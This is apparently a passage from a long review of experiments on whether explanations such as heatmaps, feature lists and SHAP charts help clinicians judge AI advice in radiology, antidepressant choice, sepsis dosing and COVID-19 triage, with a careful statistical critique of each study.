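Other researchers have made the comparison missing here, though with explanations that mark part of a medical image or show example images. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 223 physicians written diagnoses for eight chest X-rays. For half of the X-rays, chosen at random for each physician, arrows pointed to the area behind the diagnosis. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7% among physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which was not statistically significant, perhaps because they were already doing well. Every diagnosis was correct, so physicians scored a point whenever they agreed with it. The arrows may therefore have helped them see the problem or only made them more willing to agree.

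In another chest X-ray experiment, 220 physicians each reviewed eight cases and received wrong AI advice on two of them. The advice always came with an explanation, which was either boxes around the important regions or a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical X-rays. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively, which was not a significant difference. Physicians who saw boxes also came to agree with the AI's diagnosis faster, whether it was right or wrong.

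*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports an Oxford study in which nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. The ten clinicians judged 65 images at each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days when they saw a model's prediction, and 14.3 days when they also saw which parts of earlier images the model had matched to the new one. The last improvement was not significant, and since the stages always came in the same order, practice could have produced it. The weight of advice, which measures how far the clinicians moved their estimates towards the model's, rose from 0.65 to 0.71, and self-reported trust fell slightly, but neither change was significant.

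Clinicians varied widely around these averages. One clinician's average error fell by 7.1 days after the explanations appeared, and another's rose by 4.6. Nicolson and colleagues found that age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, but most of the clinicians who later called the explanations helpful had improved. One participant, whose error hardly changed, wrote that proof of an algorithm's accuracy was "as much explanation as I need". Doctors seem to treat the Centor score in much the same way.

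## Antidepressants: feature lists attached to wrong recommendations

The AI in the strep experiment was always right, so clinicians who agreed with it were right too. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) deliberately made a third of their recommendations wrong. They asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Wrong recommendations led to worse choices, and clinicians scored lowest when a wrong recommendation appeared with a list of features. The experiment doesn't show that the list caused the lower scores.

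### What the clinicians saw

Doctors choose antidepressants largely by trial and error, and a third of patients haven't recovered after trying up to four. Jacobs and colleagues wrote five case descriptions, each mentioning an antidepressant that hadn't worked, a condition that made certain drugs less suitable, and a condition that didn't affect the choice.

Each clinician judged 17 scenarios in random order. Five scenarios, one for each patient, came without advice. In the other 12, the clinician saw a recommended drug and four alternatives, with predictions of how likely the patient was to stay on each drug or stop taking it. No real model produced this advice. An expert panel considered eight of the 12 recommendations a best choice for the patient and the other four poor choices. One of the poor choices was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease. The alternatives shown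 with a poor recommendation were still reasonable, so a clinician who noticed the problem could pick a better drug from the same screen.

Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with a placebo, a sentence that said the recommendations were based on patients' diagnosis codes but gave no information about the particular patient. Others came with a feature list, which named four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The rest came with prescribing rules of thumb compiled by two experts, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. The placebo helps separate the effect of seeing any explanation from the effect of what the explanation contains.

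To score the choices, five academic psychopharmacologists rated 24 drugs for each patient as best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0). A clinician's score was the panel's most common rating for the drug the clinician picked. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it. A clinician who always took the top recommendation would have scored 0.667.

The table shows clinicians' average scores when they received advice. Its last column combines the other two, counting correct advice twice because clinicians saw twice as much of it.

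| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.362 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 0.342 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 | 0.352 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 | 0.369 |
| **All** | **0.384** | **0.299** | **0.356** |

Correct recommendations raised the average score by 0.027, which was not statistically significant, while wrong ones lowered it by a statistically significant 0.058. There were twice as many correct recommendations as wrong ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

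Clinicians evidently ignored most of the good advice, since following it would have earned them a score of 1 each time. This may have been reasonable, because a careful doctor gives little weight to an unfamiliar model, and the researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model to stop participants from forming a general view of the advice. Doctors who used one model every day could learn how often it was right.

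The scores are also surprisingly low for a group of mostly psychiatrists, given that a merely fair choice earned 0.5. The researchers recruited participants through social media, and some may not have taken much care. Others may have disagreed with the panel, whose members all came from the northeastern United States.

### Did the list make wrong advice worse?

Clinicians scored 0.095 lower when they saw wrong advice with a feature list than when they saw no advice (p = 0.004). None of the other explanations produced a significant difference from the no-advice baseline. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make over-reliance worse, but this comparison adds both a wrong recommendation and a list. To isolate the list's effect, we need to compare it with wrong recommendations that had no explanation, where clinicians scored 0.298.

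That gap is only 0.036, and a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts its margin of error at about 0.07. The list could therefore have lowered scores by as much as 0.10 or raised them by as much as 0.03.

The significance tests make the difference between wrong advice with a feature list and wrong advice without an explanation look larger than it is. Wrong advice without an explanation lowered scores by 0.059, more than half the drop with the list. Tested on its own, that drop would have been significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. But the researchers were making many comparisons and rightly applied a stricter standard to avoid false positives. Only the drop with the list met that standard, which doesn't show that the two drops differ from each other.

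Jacobs and colleagues list every pairwise comparison in a supplement. In the paper itself, they report only one significant difference between these conditions, between the feature list and the baseline. Even the largest gap between two explanations, 0.065 between the feature list and the rules of thumb, is just within the margin of error.

The researchers suggest that clinicians did worse with the feature list because it contained less information than the rules of thumb. That might matter because "insomnia" on a feature list is true of the patient whichever drug the model recommends, whereas a rule about sedating drugs gives the clinician something to check the recommendation against. But the difference in performance may be due to chance.

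The result is still disappointing. If feature lists helped clinicians recognise wrong advice, scores should have been clearly higher with the list than without it, but they were slightly lower.

The clinicians' own ratings did not reflect this. They were about equally confident with right advice, wrong advice and none, at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 5. They rated wrong advice as slightly less helpful than right advice, at 3.40 against 3.52, but the type of explanation made no significant difference to their ratings of confidence or helpfulness. Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who weren't familiar with it at all. Yet clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the advice as more helpful.

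### Biased models with and without heatmaps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested wrong advice in a larger study, using heatmaps on chest X-rays instead of feature lists. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

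After two vignettes without AI, participants saw six with a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see the predictions alone and 226 to see heatmaps as well. Three of the six vignettes used a standard model and three used deliberately biased models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one of the biased models predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs, which should have been a fairly obvious warning.

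Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little or not at all. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left participants doing worse than they did without AI.

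*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall while arguing that ways of verifying predictions are more reliable than explanations. The fall shows that the heatmaps were far from solving the problem, but not that they did any harm, because participants lost more without them.

That matters because the test should have favoured explanations. In 2020, *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* argued that explanations would help doctors mostly with systematic errors and bias, since random errors are much harder to identify. Jabbour and colleagues chose systematic errors. A feature list might have exposed the bias better, because "age 80 or over" is easier to read than a coloured patch over a collarbone. But old age is also sensible to consider when a patient may have pneumonia, so many doctors would probably have accepted it as a reason.

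Adding heatmaps to the standard model's predictions produced only a small gain, and a study of brain scans had a similar result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes the study, in which 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the model. The improvement from 87.7% to 88.5% was not significant.

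### Can a doctor check a single prediction?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanations can't show whether the prediction for a particular patient is right, and that people should rely on thorough validation of the model instead. Cinà, Röber and colleagues reply to this argument in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022). They summarise it as the view that explanations can be useful for understanding a model in general, but that users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, so they rely on unjustified intuition. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* uses the same argument to warn psychiatrists that current methods can't give the reasons behind an individual prediction.

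Cinà and colleagues accept this for images. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, a doctor can't know whether the model recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same place. But they argue that each feature in a patient record has a clear meaning, so a doctor who learns that a prediction was based on body mass index and glucose can consider whether that makes sense.

They're right that the features are easier to understand. But a feature list can help a doctor reject wrong predictions only if it looks odd more often when the prediction is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses right, and a doctor reverses its answer whenever the list looks odd to her. If the list looks odd for 10% of the right predictions and 50% of the wrong ones, she spoils 8 right answers and corrects 10 wrong ones, so she gets 82 right. If it looks odd for only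 15% of the wrong ones, she corrects just 3 and gets 75 right, fewer than the 80 she would get by ignoring the list.

Overriding the model whenever the list looks odd corrects as many predictions as it ruins only if the list is four times as likely to look odd for a wrong prediction as for a right one, because the model makes four times as many right predictions as wrong ones. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the list would have to be 19 times as likely to look odd. A more accurate model is therefore harder for a doctor to improve on by inspecting its feature lists.

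The disagreement is therefore about how often a wrong prediction has a strange-looking feature list. The antidepressant experiment used only features with clear meanings, as Cinà and colleagues require, but it can't settle this question because the researchers scripted the advice. A real model's mistakes might have produced stranger lists.

Cinà and colleagues also deny that hospitals have to choose between validation and explanation. They say that developers discard most models before testing because explanations show they are clinically implausible. This seems a strong argument for giving developers explanations, but Ghassemi and colleagues already accept that explanations can be useful for examining a model as a whole. Cinà and colleagues recommend training to address the risk that doctors will misread explanations. They compare explanations to p-values, which researchers often misuse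 but haven't abandoned.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus or trend over time. Their own view is closer to that of Ghassemi and colleagues. They think a doctor can appraise an unexplained model much as she would a drug trial, for instance by checking whether the training data included patients like hers. She needs to know how the developers built and tested the model, but not why it made each prediction. They also point out that an explanation can look rational even when the answer is wrong.

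### The UK regulator's expert group

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices in the UK, came across such an explanation when it convened a group of clinicians, regulators and data scientists to examine models that predicted heart attacks from synthetic patient records. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's findings.

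The group saw LIME charts for two predictions by a neural network. In one, the network gave a patient a 97% probability of being high-risk. The reasons included being over 75, a high weight, and a history of stroke, kidney disease and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). These were clinically valid, but the patient belonged to the low-risk group. Even a careful reading of the chart would not have revealed the error. Some errors like this are unavoidable, because many people with several risk factors never have a heart attack.

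The clinicians in the group found the LIME charts hard to interpret, although the data scientists thought they were simple. A doctor would still have to work out how the features combined to put a patient at high risk, and the clinicians doubted that anyone would have time for this in a busy clinic.

The regulators weren't very interested in why a model had made a particular prediction. They found global rankings more useful, and they thought developers should prefer simple models that perform comparably to complex ones. Here the simple model, logistic regression, had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the neural network that needed LIME to explain it. A random forest did best, at 0.96.

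In a pilot study that followed, eight clinicians from outside the group assessed ten synthetic patients, first alone and then with the neural network's prediction, its confidence and the explanations. The network was wrong about two patients. Working alone, most clinicians correctly identified all five high-risk patients, but they overestimated the risk for four of the five low-risk ones.

The majority of clinicians disagreed with the network about six patients and switched to its answer for five of them. This improved their accuracy overall, but it led them to accept one of the network's mistakes. They had correctly judged a patient to be high-risk, and several had cited diabetes, erectile dysfunction and being slightly overweight. The network put the same patient at low risk, mainly because there was no angina, atrial fibrillation or kidney disease. Those are sensible things to look for,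 and the clinicians gave up the right answer. Rating a high-risk patient as low-risk is the more dangerous kind of mistake, because the patient may go without treatment.

All eight clinicians said the explanations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. Alattal and colleagues consider such explanations essential for clinicians' trust but warn about over-reliance. Nobody in the pilot saw the predictions without the explanations, so the clinicians may have switched because of the features or because the network's confidence was so high.

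### Other experiments with wrong advice

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) included far more wrong predictions. Ten Italian clinicians saw the records of COVID-19 patients, with predictions of whether each patient needed to be in hospital. Every case came with a SHAP chart and two other kinds of explanation. Each clinician judged ten cases, five with wrong predictions. The clinicians knew that some predictions were wrong but still agreed with 86% of them on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted 72% of the wrong ones.

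This looks like severe over-reliance, but it could have other causes. The researchers showed the right predictions first, which may have given the clinicians too much faith in the later ones. A prediction also counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which wasn't necessarily the only reasonable decision. Like the British pilot, the study had no comparison without explanations.

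*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* reports that Wysocki and colleagues also noted the risk of over-reliance in their COVID-19 study, which a later section describes. The sepsis research in the next section includes a simulation with unsafe doses.

Some evidence is more favourable to explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites an experiment in which clinicians received both correct and incorrect recommendations and performed better with explanations than without. However, the performance measure combined accepting right advice with rejecting wrong advice, so the improvement could have come entirely from accepting right advice more often. The review also lists this experiment among those that found over-reliance or a related bias.

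Experience may help people resist wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which lay people who saw explanations tended to over-rely on the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its errors. But wrong advice lowered the scores of the psychiatrists in the antidepressant study, who were also experienced. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, another scoping review, found that clinicians' prior attitudes to AI and the correctness of its advice had more consistent effects than explanations did. Only five of the studies it covered measured clinicians' performance, decisions and attitudes together, so it is hard to tell why explanations did or didn't help.

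A different kind of support for advice had much larger effects. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model's advice, which sometimes included a supporting citation. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the advice. The table shows what happened when the physician and the model gave different answers.

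| | Without supporting citation | With supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who were wrong adopted the right advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physicians who were right resisted the wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

The citations seem to have made physicians more willing to accept both right and wrong advice, although the answers with citations may also have differed in other ways. Overall accuracy still improved because the model was usually right. Feature lists had no comparable effect on the psychiatrists' use of good advice. When the recommended antidepressant was right, clinicians scored 0.397 with the list and 0.394 without it.

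## Sepsis: feature lists and the doses doctors prescribe

Doses can reveal smaller amounts of influence than choices between drugs, because a doctor can move part of the way towards a recommended dose, whereas a psychiatrist either picks the recommended antidepressant or doesn't. Several experiments have measured influence this way in sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection injures its own organs. In the largest one to include a feature list, intensive-care doctors changed their doses about as much when they saw a recommendation alone as when they saw it with the list.

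### The AI Clinician

Patients with sepsis often have dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that tighten blood vessels. The AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and others published in 2018, recommends a dose of each.

The software learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. It splits each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigns each block to one of 750 states, which are groups of blocks with similar measurements. For each state, it compares 25 treatments, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor, and recommends the one with the best estimated effect on survival. It uses reinforcement learning, which can account for a treatment's later effects, because a death may result from a series of decisions.

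A recommendation therefore takes two steps. The patient's measurements determine the state, and the state determines the dose.

### Why there is no right dose to compare with

No test shows how much fluid a patient with sepsis should have had, the way a throat culture can show whether a patient has strep. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, and it is unclear which treatment to favour early on. The records show what happened to each patient on the dose they received, but not what would have happened on a different dose.

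Researchers can estimate how well a model's advice would have worked by giving more weight to patients whose doctors did what the model recommends. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) reports criticism that such estimates may be biased and that the AI Clinician's recommendations often depart from clinicians' best understanding. Critics also found that early models of this kind recommended too little treatment for the sickest patients. The cause may be the same confounding as with Prescience's oxygen setting, since the sickest patients get the most aggressive treatment.

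Asking experts doesn't produce a single answer either. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), five specialists rated 14 to 16 possible treatments for each of six deliberately difficult cases. For some patients, as many as four treatments tied for best. Critical-care physicians working without AI chose a top-rated treatment only 47.1% of the time, and as a group they chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per patient. Researchers can use such a panel to score decisions, but the score measures agreement with five specialists rather than patient survival.

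### Doses with and without the list

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured influence on doctors' prescriptions rather than accuracy. Some of them had helped build the AI Clinician, so they had little reason to want a result that reflected badly on it.

The researchers asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe the next hour's fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients, the first four for practice. Each doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, some with the AI Clinician's recommendation, and some with the recommendation and a list of five features. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare what doctors prescribed after the same recommendation with and without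 the list.

The table shows how far doses differed, on average, from those of doctors who saw the same patient without advice.

| What the doctor saw | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with feature list | 85 | 0.05 |

Both versions of the AI's advice significantly changed the doses doctors prescribed, but seeing other doctors' doses did not. Adding the feature list made no substantial difference. It also didn't noticeably slow the doctors down, since they took about 80 seconds per patient in every condition.

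These figures ignore direction, so 50 ml too much and 50 ml too little both count as 50. Doctors' doses also vary anyway, and some difference would appear even if they ignored the advice, so we can't conclude that they moved 90 ml an hour towards the AI's dose. But ordinary variation should inflate the figures with and without the list about equally, so it doesn't explain why the list added nothing.

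Advice of any kind also changed how much doctors' prescriptions varied. The doses they prescribed became more alike when the suggested dose was lower than usual, and more varied when it was higher. A hospital that hopes to standardise treatment with such software might therefore increase variation for some patients.

To explain why the list had no effect, Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion, or that the list may have been too basic to persuade anyone. Several doctors also commented that the listed features didn't seem physiologically plausible.

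The way the researchers made the list could explain some of those comments. The list ranks features by how close the patient's value is to the average for the state the software assigned them. Suppose a patient's temperature and sodium are exactly average for that state, while their lactate, a sign that the organs are short of oxygen, is twice the average. Temperature and sodium will head the list and lactate will come last, although lactate would worry a doctor most. The list accurately explains why the software put the patient in that state, but it doesn't explain why patients in that state should get that dose, which is what a prescribing doctor would want to know.

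A later study suggests that doctors get more from a list of how a patient differs from similar patients than from a list of how the patient resembles them. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) listened to 25 physicians in specialist training think aloud about complex sepsis cases. One display listed the features in which the patient most resembled 100 similar patients and, separately, those in which the patient differed most. The researchers saw no sign that the list of resemblances influenced anyone.

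For one patient, the list of unusual features included a history of heart-valve disease, though the notes said that a recent scan had found none. Four of the five physicians who saw this looked for more evidence about her heart, decided that the disease had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six who judged her case without AI gave more than a litre. The groups were so small that the difference could be chance, and nobody knows whether more fluid was the better choice. Still, it seems sensible to show doctors what is unusual about a patient, even when it turns out not to matter.

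### Accepting part of a recommendation

In the 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician using newer records and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients. The clinicians treated the first patient without AI and saw a plain recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart of five features, and for the fourth, they saw a chart ranking five alternative treatments. They decided whether to increase, reduce or maintain the fluids and the vasopressor.

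Their decisions matched the AI's on both treatments about 42% of the time, whichever version they saw. Clinicians who hadn't seen the recommendation matched it 33% of the time by coincidence. The study had only 24 decisions for each version, too few to detect a modest effect of the chart.

Counting full matches also misses most of what the clinicians did with the advice. The researchers found four patterns:

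| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It never changed their decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted some parts and rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | They accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole |
| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of every recommendation |

The negotiators might follow the advice on fluids but not on vasopressors, or agree to a vasopressor but try fluids first. Some agreed with the treatment but rejected the amount. One clinician said that giving the AI's 75 ml over four hours was "like sprinkling water on her". Seniority didn't seem to matter, since both clinicians who always accepted something were senior physicians.

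The SHAP chart was of limited use for this kind of negotiation because, like the list in the dosing experiment, it showed only why the patient belonged to a state. One clinician couldn't see why a low blood urea nitrogen should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors, which the chart didn't explain, and went against the AI. Another had assumed the recommendation was based on the pressure in the central veins, couldn't find that measurement in the chart, and spent extra effort guessing where the advice came from.

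The chart of alternative treatments came closer to explaining why the AI preferred one treatment to another. After seeing it, one clinician who had meant to restart vasopressors gave fluids instead. But the chart also showed how often other clinicians had chosen each treatment. This clinician was struck by how few had restarted vasopressors, so the AI's scores may not have caused the change.

Physicians can improve on poor advice by accepting only part of it. In the 2026 experiment with the specialist panel, Sivaraman and colleagues gave some of their 228 physicians a single recommended treatment from a different model, with no feature list. Always following the recommendation would have produced one of the panel's best treatments in 31.8% of decisions, but the physicians who saw it chose one in 56.3%. That was not significantly better than the 47.1% without AI. When the recommendation was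 poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, for example by keeping the advice about fluids and adjusting the vasopressor.

Bad advice still influenced them, though. They chose the exact treatment recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians who hadn't seen the recommendation, and the increase was not significantly larger when the advice was good. Still, these physicians corrected many weak recommendations without a list of features, so if doctors who do have a list resist bad advice, the list may not be the reason.

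### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

Doctors who can't agree on the best dose may still agree that some doses are dangerous. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment to assess the AI Clinician's safety. Members of the same group later tested whether physicians would notice extreme overdoses and underdoses. They published the experiment in two parts, as *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025).

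The 38 physicians each treated six patients with sepsis in a mock intensive-care room, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, they prescribed doses, saw a recommendation on a large screen, and then kept or changed their prescriptions. The researchers had scripted all the recommendations, and each physician saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones. When the researchers tested the cases on other doctors beforehand, 93% of the doctors' ratings matched the safe and unsafe labels.

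Each recommendation came with four explanations: a list of the five most important features, the predicted change in mortality, a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, and the three past cases that had most influenced the AI.

The researchers asked whether the physicians would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. They either stopped the dose or asked for a senior colleague's opinion in 92% of the unsafe cases. The researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, so less extreme ones would probably get through more often.

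The physicians' own prescriptions are a little less reassuring, because unsafe recommendations moved their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute, compared with 0.01 for safe ones. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two. A physician who gives extreme and moderate recommendations the same weight will move further in response to the extreme one, because it is further from their initial dose. However, the physicians whom unsafe advice influenced most also tended to ask for help.

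The researchers had physicians wear glasses that tracked where they looked, to find out whether the explanations helped. The glasses worked properly for 19 of the 38 physicians. The table shows the average number of fixations, which are moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Each explanation | 75 | 94 |

Physicians looked at the screen significantly more when the advice was unsafe, but Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of the increase to the recommendation itself. The increase for the explanations was not significant. The physicians also didn't look back at the chart or monitor significantly more, as they might have if they were trying to work out what the AI had got wrong. However, 94 is a quarter more than 75, and a study of 19 people could easily have missed a real effect.

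A more serious limitation is that each patient's explanations were identical whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so an odd feature could not have alerted physicians to the unsafe one. All the physicians saw explanations, so there is no way to tell how many unsafe doses they would have stopped without them. Most of them probably recognised an extreme dose as soon as they saw the number. The experiment does not support the idea that explanations protect patients from bad advice, but it was not a fair test of a good explanation either.

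After one of the unsafe recommendations each physician received, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, had intended to stop the dose but then let it go ahead.

### Rated usefulness and actual behaviour

After the dosing experiment, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Trainees gave an average of 2.22 and senior doctors 1.97. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained recommendations more closely, and neither did doctors who had been more enthusiastic about AI beforehand.

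Physicians' ratings didn't predict where they looked on the simulated ward either. The physicians rated the past cases lowest of the four explanations, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, but looked at them the most, relative to their size on the screen. This may only be because the past cases took longer to read than a chart.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the SHAP chart than when they saw the plain recommendation. They also rated it 1.08 points higher for helping their confidence in their decisions. But they were no more likely to follow its advice, which a study that collected only ratings would have missed. The chart always came after the plain recommendation, so some of the improvement in ratings could reflect growing familiarity with the system.

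Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations for clinicians. This seems right if the question is whether the explanation influenced a decision. But the ratings may still have been accurate about usefulness, because a doctor can benefit from the list without following the advice. Suppose two doctors each plan to give 300 ml of fluid and the AI recommends 600. One sees from the list that the recommendation doesn't account for the patient's heart failure, keeps to 300, and rates the list 5. The other barely looks at the list, accepts 600, and rates the list 1. The first doctor followed the advice less but was right to rate the list higher.

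To rule this out, researchers would need to know which recommendations were worth following, and in sepsis they usually don't. They also collected only one rating, at the end of the experiment, which may be too crude to compare with decisions about a dozen different patients.

Some evidence suggests that doctors' ratings do reflect how they use advice. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, the twelve negotiators rated the usefulness of the AI's recommendations at 4.6 out of 7 on average, while the other clinicians averaged 2.8. However, these ratings were for the recommendations, and a doctor can find a recommendation useful without benefiting from the features shown beside it.

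### Sepsis software in working hospitals

Hospital sepsis software has mostly warned staff that a patient may have sepsis and left the treatment to them. Clinicians have accepted two of these warning systems, Sepsis Watch and the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, at the hospitals that use them. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest three reasons, none of which depends on showing why the system raised the alarm: developers could check the warnings against known diagnoses, the systems helped staff coordinate care, and doctors who distrusted a warning could easily ignore it.

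Acceptance hasn't reliably led to better care. Smith writes in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that AI tools for detecting sepsis produced statistically minimal results for years, then describes newer research on the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the modest results partly to warnings that don't change what clinicians do. Doctors often report that such systems flag patients they already know about, and listing the contributing factors wouldn't make such a warning more useful.

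A hospital could test such a list by choosing at random which warnings include it and comparing how quickly patients get treatment.

Using dose recommendations in practice raises the more basic question of whether the software runs reliably. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is a protocol for a study that aims to confirm this in four British intensive-care units. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) reports that few AI decision support systems are ever evaluated in practice.

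Several clinicians in the 2023 think-aloud study said they would decide before using a system how much to trust it, based on its published methods and results. One said that a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* showing better outcomes would make the AI "kind of useful".

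## COVID-19: whether explanations raise satisfaction, trust and understanding

Clinicians generally expect explanations to make them trust AI more. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how an AI system produces its outputs increases trust. Only 47% agreed that such systems are reliable and accurate.

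These answers show what clinicians believe about explanations in general. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in Manchester and Vienna tested this belief by giving clinicians advice with and without an explanation. In the Manchester study, explanations did not significantly raise satisfaction, trust or understanding. In Vienna, doctors followed explained advice no more than unexplained advice, but months later they remembered trusting the explained system more.

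### A risk score with and without its reasons

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested CORONET, an online tool that helps staff decide whether to admit a patient with both cancer and COVID-19. Its random forest model scores each patient from 0 to 3. The tool recommends discharge for scores below 1.0 and admission for scores above it. A score above 2.3 suggests a high risk of severe illness.

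The 23 participants (18 doctors, four nurses and a pharmacist) judged ten invented patients online. For the first five patients, they saw the recommendation and the score on a coloured bar. For the other five, they also saw two charts. A scatter plot showed the patient's score among the scores of the patients used to develop the tool, with each point coloured by that patient's outcome, so participants could see that some people with low scores had died. A bar chart of SHAP contributions showed which features pushed this patient's score towards admission and which towards discharge.

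Participants answered the same questions about the tool after each set of five patients. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of participants.

| Rating | Higher with the explanation | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Help in making safe decisions | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Reassurance when the tool agrees with them | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Understanding of when and why the tool is wrong | 6 | 13 | 4 |
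| Help when they are unsure what to do | 12 | 6 | 5 |

None of the changes was statistically significant, including those on the questions about trust, but with only 23 participants the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The table shows that some participants liked the tool more with the explanation and others liked it less, so the explanation doesn't seem to have produced a small improvement for everyone. On reassurance, more participants rated the tool lower with the explanation than rated it higher.

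Of the seven questions compared, the one about help in uncertain cases came closest to a significant result (p = 0.056). Wysocki and colleagues overstate this result when they call it strong evidence that explanations help with ambiguous patients. If the explanation affected none of the answers and the answers were unrelated, there would still be about a one in three chance of at least one p-value this low. The answers were related, so the true chance is probably lower, but the result is better treated as a reason for another study.

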